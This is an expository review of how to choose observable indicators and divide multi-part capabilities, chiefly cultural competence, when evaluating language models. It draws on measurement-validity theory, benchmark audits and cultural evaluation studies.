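# Choosing observable indicators for multi-part capabilities in language model evaluation

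## What an indicator is and where it sits in a measurement

In language model evaluation, an indicator is a defined, observable property of a model's behaviour whose value counts as evidence about something nobody can observe directly. Evaluators need indicators because many of the capabilities they care about are abstract, such as reasoning, clinical skill and cultural competence (the ability to respond well to people across different cultures). A tester can read a model's answer to a question about wedding customs, but can only infer the competence behind it. Social scientists have faced the same problem for more than fifty years in measuring concepts such as ideology and democracy, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

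Suppose a user asks how to tip the driver after a cab ride in Manhattan. Taxi drivers get 15–20 percent of the total fare, according to New York City Tourism & Conventions' *Tipping and Sales Tax*, and passengers can tip in an app or in cash, according to the City of New York's *taxi fare* page. A good answer takes more than these facts. The model has to detect that the answer depends on local custom, which is not true of a question about the area of a circle, and infer from "Manhattan" that New York's custom applies. It then has to retrieve that custom accurately and explain it in a way that suits the user, who may come from a country where nobody tips drivers.

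The question is an example from *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), which calls the whole capability "cultural intelligence". The capability is a construct, an abstract quality that evaluators can only infer from what they observe. Its parts are the narrower capabilities that an evaluator divides it into. Dev and colleagues divide it into sensing (detecting that a query depends on culture), scoping (identifying which culture it concerns) and fluency (producing a knowledgeable and appropriate answer). *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (2026) instead has three levels, called awareness, sensitivity and competence.

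Dev and colleagues classify the cab question under scoping. The indicator is "contextual disambiguation", roughly whether the response applies the custom of the place that the question implies. An evaluation objective states what testing an indicator should establish about the model, in this case that it can connect an implicit geographic marker, Manhattan, with New York's tipping culture. The question is the probe, the prompt that produces the behaviour. A scoring rule is the procedure that turns a response into a value. Dev and colleagues' example does not include one, but a simple rule would give one point to an answer that recommends tipping 15–20 percent of the fare and none to any other.

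### From a general idea to a number

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, described four levels that lead from a general idea to a score. They were writing for political scientists, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt the scheme to generative AI. In their version, the first level is the background concept, the full range of meanings that people attach to a term. The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition that the evaluator chooses from that range. The third consists of measurement instruments, the procedures and materials that produce scores, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules and aggregation methods. The fourth consists of the measurements, which are the scores themselves.

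Wallach and colleagues illustrate the levels with the example of measuring how much text that demeans social groups appears in a system's outputs. The background concept covers every social group and every idea of what demeans one. The evaluator narrows it, perhaps to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopts a definition in terms of dehumanizing or offensive associations and threats to people's security or dignity. That definition still leaves a lot open, so to connect it with something observable, the evaluator turns to fields such as sociolinguistics and social psychology, where researchers have identified linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal, an inanimate object or a disease.

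Each pattern then becomes an indicator, an integer that records how many times the pattern occurs in one output. The definition must also specify how the indicators relate to the concept, including whether the concept causes them or consists of them (measurement theorists call the first kind reflective and the second formative). In this example the values simply add up. If n₁ is the count for the first pattern in an output, n₂ the count for the second, and so on up to the last pattern K, then

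extent of demeaning text in the output = n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K.

An output that compares a group to an animal twice and to a disease once scores 3. The total for a set of outputs is the sum of their scores.

Small choices at this stage change what the number means. In an earlier version of the example, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) proposed a classifier that marks each pattern as present or absent. An output with ten animal comparisons would then get the same label as an output with one. These labels are adequate for counting the outputs that contain demeaning text, but not for measuring how much of it they contain. Adding up the labels also gives every pattern the same weight, so a comparison to an object counts as much as a comparison to a disease, though someone from one of the groups might well consider one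 worse than the other.

The evaluator builds nothing until this is done. A person or a program then has to count the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at spotting them, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. Human annotators need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and pilot studies to reveal disagreements. The evaluator also needs a procedure for adding up the counts.

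To take a measurement with an instrument, the evaluator needs outputs to score, and so must decide which outputs the claim is about. A sample from ordinary use shows what a typical user is likely to encounter. Outputs from adversarial use, where people try to make the system misbehave, are more useful to a developer designing protections. The same instrument will probably give very different totals for the two samples, and both totals are valid.

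Wallach and colleagues add a step that runs in the other direction, which they call interrogation. Before relying on the scores, the evaluator checks them and the instruments for validity, and may go back to revise the definition. Applied to the cab question, the scheme looks like this:

| Level | Content for the cab question | Work that leads onward |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by cultural competence | Choose a definition, divide it into parts and define indicators for each part |
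| Systematized concept | Scoping as one part, with an indicator for whether an answer applies the custom of the place implied | Write probes and scoring rules, and decide how to combine the values |
| Measurement instruments | The Manhattan question and others like it, with the rule for awarding a point | Decide which questions and users the claim covers, draw a sample and run the test |
| Measurements | The points that a model earns | Check the scores against the definition and revise whichever level is at fault |

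### Two uses of the word "indicator"

Wallach and colleagues place the choice of indicators in the definition stage, before anyone builds a test. Adcock and Collier use "indicators" as the name for the third level of their scheme, which covers any systematic scoring procedure, from a simple measure to a complex index. Dev and colleagues also start from Adcock and Collier, but choose their indicators during operationalization, the step from definition to instrument. Across these papers, "indicator" can therefore mean either a property of a model's output or the method for scoring it.

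The narrower sense, in which an indicator is only the property, is useful because it lets people who cannot read evaluation code criticize the choice of indicators. Wallach et al. imagine a colleague who notices that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, and members of the affected groups who point out that it omits calling people with disabilities "inspirational". Both omissions are faults in the definition, which would remain even if the counting were perfect. An audit might also find a bug that drops one indicator from the sum, but that is a fault in the instrument and would not come up in a discussion of what counts as demeaning.

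Adcock and Collier make a similar distinction using the example of a researcher who scores Mexico before 2000 as 5 out of 10 for democracy. A critic might say that the score misrepresents Mexico under the researcher's own definition of democracy, or that the definition is poor. Adcock and Collier treat only the first complaint as a question of measurement validity, while Wallach and colleagues would examine both with the same tools. Their wider approach seems preferable for a construct as disputed as cultural competence, provided that the evaluator records whether each complaint is about the score or the definition.

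### Validity and reliability

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. Reliability is the degree to which the score stays the same when things that should not matter change, such as the wording of a question or who marks the answer. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates unreliability with a statistical model of teacher effectiveness. The model scored a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though hardly anyone's teaching changes that much in a year.

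The opposite failure is harder to notice. Suppose an evaluator asks a model the Manhattan question a hundred times and it recommends 15–20 percent every time, so its score is perfectly stable. Suppose also that the model gives American answers whatever place the question mentions. It then earns full marks on an indicator of whether a model can use the word "Manhattan" to find the right custom, even though the word made no difference to its answer. The evaluator could expose the problem by asking the same question about a city where passengers do not tip, but not by repeating the original question.

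Defaults of this kind are common. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers vary by country, such as the legal drinking age, in 12 languages and without naming a place. In the languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50 percent of responses on average, compared with the 26 percent expected from places that happen to share it. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven models about matters such as taxes and labour protections, also without naming a country. When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5 percent of the responses to English prompts assumed the United States. *The Culture Within* (2026) also reports that models treat the norms of English-speaking countries as the default. Because the cab question names a place, these results cannot show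 that any particular model passed it by default, but they are a good reason not to test scoping with American places alone.

Adcock and Collier describe a disagreement among methodologists about how reliability and validity are related. Some treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity, so erratic scores can still be valid on average. Others do not consider scores valid if they contain much random error. The always-American model's scores are invalid on either view because their error is systematic.

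No single test settles validity. Adcock and Collier found 37 different adjectives attached to the word in the literature, and they recommend treating the various procedures as sources of evidence for one overall judgement. Jacobs and Wallach use seven headings:

- **Face validity:** the scores look plausible.
- **Content validity:** the measure covers what belongs to the construct and leaves out what does not.
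- **Convergent validity:** the scores correlate with those from other, already validated measures of the same construct.
- **Discriminant validity:** the scores correlate with measures of other constructs only as far as those constructs are themselves related.
- **Predictive validity:** the scores predict related things that the test did not include.
- **Hypothesis validity:** the scores bear out what researchers already have reason to believe about the construct.
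- **Consequential validity:** the effects of using the scores, on people and institutions, are acceptable.

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree. Wallach and colleagues point out that it also depends on the setting. An evaluator who uses an instrument on a new population or for a new purpose therefore has to gather evidence of validity again.

### What benchmark builders do in practice

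Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how closely published benchmarks follow steps like these. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and used keywords, automated screening and manual review to narrow them to 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. A team of 29 experts then coded the papers. Of the 445, 78.2 percent defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, 61.2 percent treated it as a composite of several abilities, and 53.4 percent gave some evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

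The first figure is only partly reassuring, because the reviewers classed 47.8 percent of the definitions as contested. A definition can also fail to connect the construct to anything observable, which is Wallach and colleagues' criticism of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both give a general definition of a stereotype and then move almost directly to the instrument. The crowdworkers therefore had to rely on their own ideas, for instance about whether a true generalization about a group is a stereotype. The 53.4 percent also reflects a loose standard of evidence, since the reviewers' examples include authors suggesting that their design better captured what users want.

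The percentages are not especially reliable. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to the same answer on about 76 percent of papers. This much disagreement could shift any one figure by several points, though it is unlikely to explain the gap between 78.2 and 16.0. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

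Reporting of uncertainty may have improved since, at least in one part of the field. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audited papers from 2024 to 2026 in which a language model judges the outputs of other systems, and found that about 46 percent of the eligible papers reported uncertainty. This figure and the earlier one do not establish a trend, because the later audit covered a narrower kind of paper and a language model did the coding, with about 88 percent agreement on the items that people checked by hand.

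For constructs with several parts, the 61.2 percent matters most, because a composite needs more than one score. Bean and colleagues illustrate this with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its creators present it as a probe of informal reasoning, but they attribute its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the problems also require arithmetic. The scoring rule checks only whether the final answer matches, so a model that misreads a problem and one that reasons badly about it both get zero. Bean and colleagues therefore advise benchmark builders to identify the components of a construct and measure each one separately.

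## Dividing the capability into parts

The advice to measure each component separately doesn't explain how to identify the components. An evaluator can identify the components of grade-school mathematics from the problems, but those of cultural competence are harder to identify. Evaluators have drawn them from three sources: existing theories, usually about people; existing tests; and the demands of the job the model will do.

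An existing theory supplies parts that researchers have debated for decades, but those parts reflect the setting the researchers had in mind. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, by Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, starts from three models of intercultural skill. Researchers developed these models mainly for workplaces, education and people posted abroad, so they describe an outsider learning to deal with another culture. But many people who ask a chatbot about a family funeral are insiders who want help with their own relatives. Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

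An audit of existing tests can only find what earlier testers thought to include. Dev and colleagues used one to list the topics that belong to culture, but they sensibly also drew up a separate list from anthropology, sociology and linguistics and reconciled the two. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues examined 20 cultural benchmarks in *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2026) and concluded that most of the prominent ones treat culture as facts to recall or attitudes to survey. A list of the parts of cultural competence based on those benchmarks would include knowledge and values, but probably nothing about holding a conversation.

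Choosing the parts of a capability for a planned use keeps them relevant, but it can leave out a part that matters in other uses. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adapt health advice to a user's cultural norms. It included only questions that a language model judged relevant to more than 90 percent of the norms being tested. Culture therefore matters to every question, so an evaluator who used this design for a general assistant could not detect whether it brings up culture where it is irrelevant.

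### Sensing, scoping and fluency

Dev and colleagues define intelligence by outward behaviour, as the capacity to act effectively when contexts change. They divide it into parts that correspond to the stages of answering a request.

For sensing, they call a request "culturally laden" if it depends on culture, such as a question about a typical breakfast, and "culturally agnostic" if it doesn't, such as a question about the boiling point of water. A question can be laden even if it has the same correct answer everywhere. For example, the postures of Bharatanatyam, an Indian classical dance, are the same worldwide, but they belong to a particular tradition.

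Scoping means using cues to work out which part of the world a request concerns, or whether it concerns the whole world. A cue may be explicit, such as "in Tokyo", or implicit, such as the word "poriyal", which suggests a Tamil context. Cues may also come from earlier turns of the conversation, a user profile or an IP address. They can conflict, as when someone with an American IP address calls their home a "flat", so the model has to judge how confident to be. If the cues don't resolve the scope, the model should acknowledge the ambiguity rather than default to a Western answer.

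Once the model has settled the scope, the rest is fluency, which Dev and colleagues split into three:

- **Epistemic fidelity** is accurate and wide-ranging knowledge. Asked about a Christian wedding in Kerala, a model should know the *minnukettu* ceremony. It fails if it describes Western Christian weddings, or Keralan weddings in general.
- **Representational richness** is the ability to preserve variety within a culture. An account of breakfast in India should include the *parathas* of the north as well as the *idli* and *dosa* of the south.
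- **Pragmatic proficiency** is the ability to fit content, tone and register to the people involved. To put "no worries" into a formal Japanese business email, a model needs *keigo*, the honorific forms of the language, and not a literal translation.

The parts are ordered by presumed complexity, from remembering facts to using them to create something new. This order has a drawback for measurement, because a model that overlooks the word "Kerala" never shows what it knows about Kerala, so a low knowledge score may reflect poor scoping.

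### Awareness, sensitivity and competence

Nejadgholi and colleagues instead derive their parts by cutting down theories of how people deal with cultural difference. Bennett's Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity (DMIS), from 1986, describes six stages in how a person regards cultural difference: denial, defence, minimization, acceptance, adaptation and integration. Earley and Ang's theory of Cultural Intelligence (CQ), from 2003, has four dimensions: motivation, cognition, behaviour and metacognition (monitoring and adjusting one's own thinking). Deardorff's Process Model of Intercultural Competence (PMIC), from 2006, is a cycle in which attitudes, knowledge and skills lead to internal outcomes, such as empathy, and external ones, such as appropriate behaviour.

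The derivation takes three steps. Nejadgholi and colleagues first identify which components can be observed in language, and set aside the motives and feelings that they consider exclusive to humans. They keep the DMIS stages, even though these are worldviews, because people at each stage talk in a recognizable way. Someone in Denial, for instance, might say "people everywhere are basically the same". Next, they regroup the remaining components into knowledge, framing and adaptation. Finally, they restate each group as a level of capability that an AI system could show.

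| Human model | Set aside | Awareness | Sensitivity | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMIS | Nothing | None | Denial, defence, minimization, acceptance, integration | Adaptation |
| CQ | Motivation | Cognition | None | Metacognition, behaviour |
| PMIC | Attitudes, internal outcomes | Knowledge | Its emphasis on appropriateness | Skills, external outcomes |

Awareness means retrieving accurate information without inventing customs or merging distinct groups. Sensitivity concerns whose perspective the model's first response treats as normal and whether its wording ranks one culture above another. Competence, which refers only to the top level in this scheme, means adapting over later turns as the user reveals more.

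The division between human and machine is not exact. Nejadgholi and colleagues set aside Deardorff's internal outcomes, which include adaptability, yet they make adaptation their highest level. They can defend this because they define a capability as behaviour in a particular interaction, not as a lasting trait. Under that definition, an evaluator can report only that a model adapted in the conversations tested, not that it is adaptable.

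Neither paper tests its division on a model, so neither can show that real systems are strong in one part and weak in another, and for now the choice between the two divisions rests on conceptual arguments.

### One request under both divisions

Nejadgholi and colleagues illustrate their three levels with a user who says they are from Japan and asks for help apologizing to an older colleague for a mistake at work. The user has not said where the office is or whether the colleague is Japanese, so Japanese etiquette may not apply, even though the request seems to be about it. The table shows where what a good assistant does would be recorded under each division.

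| What the assistant does | Sensing, scoping and fluency | Awareness, sensitivity and competence |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the form of the apology as dependent on culture | Sensing | No level of its own |
| Asks where the colleague works, or states an assumption | Scoping | No clear place in a first response |
| Describes Japanese customs of apology correctly | Epistemic fidelity | Awareness |
| Allows for differences between firms and generations | Representational richness | Awareness and sensitivity |
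| Drafts the apology in a suitably respectful register | Pragmatic proficiency | Awareness, in part |
| Avoids presenting Japanese practice as strange or backward | Representational richness and pragmatic proficiency | Sensitivity |
| Rewrites the draft when the user adds that the colleague is a close friend | Scoping and pragmatic proficiency, if the test has a second turn | Competence |

The largest gap in the awareness division is at the start, where it has no part for recognizing which norms are relevant to a request. A model that gives every Japanese user advice about honorifics, whatever they ask, could do well on all the facts and lose no marks for applying them where they are irrelevant. Nejadgholi and colleagues come close to this point in their limitations, where they describe identifying the relevant norms and obtaining missing information before answering as an understudied form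 of metacognition.

Dev and colleagues have the opposite weakness. Their definitions allow for adaptation, since they count dialogue history as a cue for scoping, but each of their example probes is a single question. An evaluator who copied those examples would record a good first draft but would not learn whether the model could change it.

Testers can observe adaptation if they design the conversation to elicit it. In *CultureConverse*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users from 10 East and Southeast Asian regions who revealed their circumstances over three to five planned phases. The assistant saw only the conversation, while a second language model judged the transcript with access to the user's identity, the relevant taboos and the criteria for success. They ran 14,610 of these conversations with 18 assistants.

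The design makes adaptation visible, but the scores do not isolate it. In one episode, a Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a tea ceremony at a hotel. In the third message, he complains that the assistant overlooked the fire risk from incense, which he had not mentioned before. The assistant responds with scripts and a safety checklist, and the judge gives the whole conversation 5 for helpfulness. An assistant that asked about ritual items before any complaint could receive the same score. To measure adaptation separately, an evaluator would have to score the change from one turn to the next.

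Varadarajan and colleagues score adaptation more directly. They created 60 personas from six cultures and gave each a history of 18 conversations that reveal the persona's norms without stating where the person comes from. For example, some personas hesitate to question a doctor. Each persona then asks 52 health questions. The scoring separates norms that the persona follows from norms that it avoids. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, accommodated 6.5 percent of the norms that personas follow and 51.7 percent of those they avoid.

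The higher figure overstates how well GPT-5.2 adapts. With no history to adapt to, the model still scored 47.3 percent on the norms that personas avoid. Most of its apparent success therefore came from its ordinary answers, which happen to suit people who do not keep those norms. A single "adaptation" score would not have shown this.

### Writing down what a part means

The labels for these parts are ordinary words, and two evaluators can easily mean different things by "sensitivity". Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that a construct gets its meaning from its stated relations to other constructs and to observable tasks. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who proposed this idea in 1955, called the set of relations a nomological network. On this view, an evaluator should write down this network before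 building any test.

Psychologists commonly place reasoning, for example, in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which has three layers: narrow tasks, broad capabilities and one general factor. Reasoning is a broad capability, and its tasks include drawing conclusions from premises, planning, and continuing number sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The theoretical network for reasoning includes these tasks and its expected relations to other capabilities. Reasoning should rise with working memory and be largely independent of emotional intelligence, and an evaluator can later check both expectations against the correlations between scores. A test made up only of number sequences would leave out most of reasoning as the network defines it.

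Two other accounts of validity compete with this one. Messick, and later Kane, held that validity is a property of the inferences people draw from a score and of how they use it. Freiesleben finds this inferential account useful for justifying decisions but of little help in explaining what the construct is. He points out that Kane himself thought inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a supporting network.

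Under Borsboom's stricter causal account, a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning exists in the test-taker and differences in reasoning cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet show this for language models. Researchers who study the models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks or concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, and nothing that corresponds reliably to reasoning as a whole.

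The network account has an obvious weak point, which is that CHC is a theory about people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, compare giving a model a psychological test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The device may well return a number, but the arm has no pulse. They model a person's answer to a test item as

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise,

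where the loading is how strongly the item reflects the trait. Test designers estimate these values from a human sample, and nothing guarantees that they hold for models. A personality questionnaire shows how badly this can mislead. It often words some items positively and others negatively, so a model that picks the same option every time can end up near the middle of the scale. Human averages are often near the middle too, and the model then seems to have a normal human personality.

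Freiesleben accepts that a network for models may eventually look different from CHC. He would still begin with the human theory, because people who read that a model "reasons" will understand the word as they would for a person. If a model scores high on reasoning and low on working memory, the test or the theory may be at fault, and he would suspect the test first. Sühr and colleagues want new constructs made for machines, but they partly agree with him, saying that any claim using a word with a clear human meaning has to fit what psychologists know about the human trait.

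His reply works better for reasoning than for cultural competence, which has no theory as well established as CHC. The three intercultural models differ even in structure, since one is a sequence of stages, another a set of dimensions and the third a cycle. An evaluator can still write down modest expectations, for example, that good scoping should improve answers when a question only hints at a place and make no difference when it names one. An evaluator who cannot say what a part should and should not correlate with has probably not finished defining it.

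### Culture as something people do

A division can meet all these demands and still rest on a poor idea of culture. Anthropologists generally treat culture as something people practise, argue about and change in particular situations, and not as a stock of facts that belongs to a country. AlKhamissi and colleagues apply this view to benchmarks, which they sort by whether they treat culture as knowledge, as preference, as dynamics (meaning that people create in interaction) or as bias. They find six recurring faults:

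- drawing material from platforms whose users are mostly Western and urban;
- treating countries as cultures;
- letting a few annotators stand for a whole group;
- reducing moral judgement to survey scales;
- assuming that members of a culture agree;
- removing the context from scenarios.

The criticism gives a persuasive list of faults to look for, but weaker evidence of how common they are. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the benchmarks by hand and do not claim they are representative. Their classification is also inconsistent in places. The table of faults has 21 rows, not 20, and does not mark the bias benchmark BBQ for missing context, although the text criticizes BBQ for that.

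In cultural competence, the objection applies most to epistemic fidelity and awareness, because both compare a model's answer with a reference. If half the people in a town have stopped observing a custom, scoring against a reference that records only the custom will penalize a good answer. Representational richness allows for some of this disagreement, and adaptation allows for more.

Varadarajan and colleagues partly address this in how they build personas. They give each persona a score of +1 or −1 on each of a culture's values, then average the scores for the values behind each norm. The persona follows the norm if the average is positive, avoids it if the average is negative, and is neutral if the average is zero. Two people from the same culture can then want different advice. An anthropologist might still object that the list of norms is fixed and comes from outside the conversation.

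If customs keep changing and people belong to many groups at once, no list of cultures will ever be complete. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, conclude that evaluators should test how a model copes with a culture it does not know. In their example, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to impersonate the friends of two islanders by studying the messages. Then a third islander arrives and asks for a friend whose messages the octopus has never seen. Refusing would leave the newcomer without help, and bluffing would soon sound wrong. The best course is to notice that the pattern is new, keep the conversation going and learn quickly.

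The corresponding ability in people is called meta-cultural competence, and Saha and colleagues propose two parts for AI systems. Variational awareness means knowing that practices differ and roughly how. Explication and negotiation means making clear what the system does not know about the user's culture and finding it out with few questions. They suggest a measure only for variational awareness. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right and one-third on the left, so a model should be uncertain about the side of the road when a question names no country, and much more certain when it names one. With *H* for the uncertainty (entropy) of the model's answer, the measure is

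Δ = average over countries of [*H*(no country named) − *H*(country named)].

For a model with perfect knowledge of driving, the first term is 0.92 bits and the second is zero, so Δ is 0.92.

In a demonstration, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 25 questions about everyday customs with and without the names of five countries. Naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty for only 24 percent of questions about Iran and 48 percent about India and the United States. Accuracy followed a different pattern and was lowest for the United States, at 36 percent. That fits the idea that knowledge and variational awareness are separate, but a test of one small model on five countries cannot establish it. A model also scores well on this measure if it becomes confident of the wrong answer, and testers cannot calculate the measure for commercial models whose developers withhold the probabilities.

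### Checking a division before building on it

An evaluator can find many of these problems before writing any probes. To check coverage, the evaluator can collect real requests and complaints and try to assign each one to a part. The habit of giving American answers to questions that name no country fits under scoping. In the other division, it fits best under sensitivity, which includes whose perspective the answer treats as normal. That division has no clear place for the unanswered question of where the Japanese user works. Members of the cultures concerned should do some of the sorting, since they are likely to notice complaints that an outsider's theory leaves out.

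Separability is harder to check. Two parts deserve separate scores only if a model could have one without the other and a tester could tell. The health study shows one way to test this. Varadarajan and colleagues first gave models the conversation histories, then gave them the persona's norms outright, so the models didn't have to infer them. GPT-5.2's success with norms that the persona follows rose from 6.5 to 22.2 percent, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4.9 to 26.7 percent. Working out the norms is therefore part of the difficulty, but applying them seems to be a larger part. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-5.2 also wrote the scoring checklists and did the scoring, and it agreed with two human annotators on only 64 and 62 percent of the responses they checked.

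Sensing and scoping are harder to separate. A model that gives an American answer to a question about Japan may have missed that culture matters, or may have noticed and picked the wrong culture. Asking the model whether a question depends on culture may not separate them, because a model that classifies questions correctly on request may still ignore the distinction when it answers them.

Each part should be observable, meaning that the evaluator can describe a transcript that shows success and one that shows failure. Sensing usually needs a pair of transcripts. In one, the Japanese user asks for help with an apology, and in the other, for the area of a circle. Only the first answer should take Japan into account. Adaptation needs at least two turns. If nobody can write such transcripts for a part, it will not support an indicator, though it may still belong in a theory.

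The last check is whether a low score on a part would change what anyone does. Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest that a narrow question-answering system needs at least awareness, while a school chatbot needs all three levels. For example, a pupil might ask why some communities prefer spiritual healing, then mention that their own community relies on herbal remedies. Dev and colleagues note that a developer launching in one country can give less weight to worldwide variety. If low scores on two parts would lead to the same decision, the evaluator can merge them to save effort. For an assistant that drafts messages at work, an evaluator could sensibly use sensing, scoping and fluency from Dev and colleagues, and score adaptation over several turns as a separate part.

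## Choosing indicators for each part

After choosing parts such as sensing, scoping and fluency, an evaluator has to decide which features of a model's behaviour count as evidence about each one. Dev and colleagues offer eleven indicators as examples and don't claim the list is complete.

| Part | Indicator | What the evaluator looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Salience detection | Whether the model separates questions that depend on culture from those that don't |
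| Scoping | Scope resolution | Whether it recognizes that a question, such as whether to finish the food on one's plate, has no single worldwide answer |
| Scoping | Contextual disambiguation | Whether it uses an indirect clue, such as "Manhattan", to find the right custom |
| Epistemic fidelity | Specific artifact retrieval | Whether it names real and local things, such as lesser-known places to visit in Brazil |
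| Epistemic fidelity | Factual accuracy | Whether it describes a tradition correctly, without borrowing from a neighbouring culture |
| Representational richness | Global diversity | Whether a list of, say, popular musicians extends beyond the West |
| Representational richness | Intra-cultural variance | Whether an account of a culture includes its internal differences |
| Representational richness | Stereotype avoidance | Whether a description gets past clichés |
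| Pragmatic proficiency | Norm adherence | Whether it judges a social situation by local norms |
| Pragmatic proficiency | Cultural adaptation | Whether it fits an idiom to another language and its social hierarchy |
| Pragmatic proficiency | Culturally resonant generation | Whether its writing for a local audience, such as café customers in Naples, draws on what matters to them |

The list has only one indicator for sensing, so any flaw in that indicator directly affects the sensing score. It has none for adaptation over several turns, so an evaluator who treats adaptation as a separate part has to add one. Some of the indicators also overlap. A description of Mexico City that avoids clichés will often mention more of the city's variety too, and the same sentences then raise the scores for both stereotype avoidance and intra-cultural variance.

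### Right answers and appropriate answers

Dev and colleagues distinguish two types of indicator. A knowledge-based indicator records whether an answer is correct by comparing it with an outside source of truth, such as a list of the ingredients in a regional dish. A perception-based indicator records whether an answer is appropriate, usually by asking people to judge it or by using a language model trained to imitate their judgements.

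Factual accuracy is clearly knowledge-based and culturally resonant generation is clearly perception-based, but several of the other parts could be either. For norm adherence, for example, Dev and colleagues ask whether it was acceptable for a guest at a dinner party in Brazil to leave food on the plate. An evaluator could write down the correct answer in advance and check for it, or show the model's answer to Brazilians and ask what they think of it. Global diversity doesn't fit neatly into either type, because a program can count how many of the musicians in a list come from each continent, but a person has to decide how much variety is enough.

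A model can know every rule of Japanese honorifics and still write a stiff, unsuitable email, which a knowledge-based indicator would miss. Perception-based indicators depend on who does the judging. If most raters belong to the dominant culture, they may call an answer fluent because it matches their own expectations, even though the community it concerns finds it odd. Dev and colleagues recommend using both types together. But checking facts costs much less than recruiting raters from many communities, so an evaluator trying to save money can end up with several indicators that all measure epistemic fidelity under different names.

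### Four kinds of behaviour to record

The choice of indicator also determines what the model has to do. Most tests of cultural competence record one of four kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | What it isolates | What it costs | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to a value survey | Which of several stated positions the model picks | Very little, because the questions exist and a program can score them | Whether the model acts on that position, or can help people who hold another |
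| Multiple-choice knowledge | Whether the model can recognize a fact, apart from how well it writes | Little to score, but people who know the culture must write and check the questions | Whether the model would recall the fact without a list of options, or use it well |
| Open-ended text | What the model does with its knowledge in an ordinary task | Human raters, or an automatic measure that itself needs checking | Which ability was missing when the answer is poor |
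| Conversation over several turns | Whether the model asks questions and changes course | Real or simulated users, and long transcripts to score | Which turn earned the score, unless the evaluator scores each one |

The usual sources for value surveys are the World Values Survey and Hofstede's scores for national cultures. These surveys are attractive because thousands of people have already answered the same questions, but they record a model's own leaning rather than a skill. A model that gives secular answers throughout could still help a family plan a religious funeral, and a model whose answers match the average Indonesian's could be useless to an Indonesian user.

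A forced-choice format can also create a preference that the model would not otherwise express. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gives models short scenarios with two legitimate courses of action, and scores how often they choose the option at one end of a value scale. It takes this format from an earlier benchmark, *CDEval*, which also let GPT-4 answer a few items freely. Five of the six answers favoured neither side. The sample is too small to prove much, but it shows that a forced choice can hide a balanced answer. Researchers disagree about the general effect. *GYROval* cites one group that found cultural differences grew when models could answer freely, and another that found open and closed formats fairly consistent.

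Multiple-choice questions suit facts better than values because facts have a right answer to recognize. Establishing that answer takes work. According to Didenko and colleagues, five people checked each of CulturalBench's 1,696 questions, and at least four had to agree. Guessing and a habit of choosing certain letters also add to the score. On 1,000 balanced questions with four options each, LLaMA-30B, an older model, chose A 34.6 percent of the time and D only 15.8 percent.

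*Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (Bhatt and Diaz, 2024) was an early attempt to measure open-ended text. Bhatt and Diaz asked six models, now old, to explain 345 topics and write children's stories on 35 others, each time for a person of a named nationality. With 193 nationalities and repeated sampling, this produced more than 370,000 stories and 3.6 million explanations. They then counted the word changes needed to turn one output into another and identified the words most typical of each country.

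The outputs differed more between nationalities than between repeated attempts for the same nationality, so the models were responding to the cue. Many of the typical words were apt. Explanations of politics mentioned the Bundestag for Germans and the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, for Indians. The stories are harder to interpret. In one model's American story, a boy called Tommy finds a shiny red apple in a park, and in its Indian story, a boy called Raj plays near a mango tree in a small village. These changes raise the measured variation, but a reader scoring stereotype avoidance might well mark the Indian story down. Bhatt and Diaz did not check whether the adaptations were correct or run a full human evaluation, so their measure shows that a model adapts but not whether anyone would want it to.

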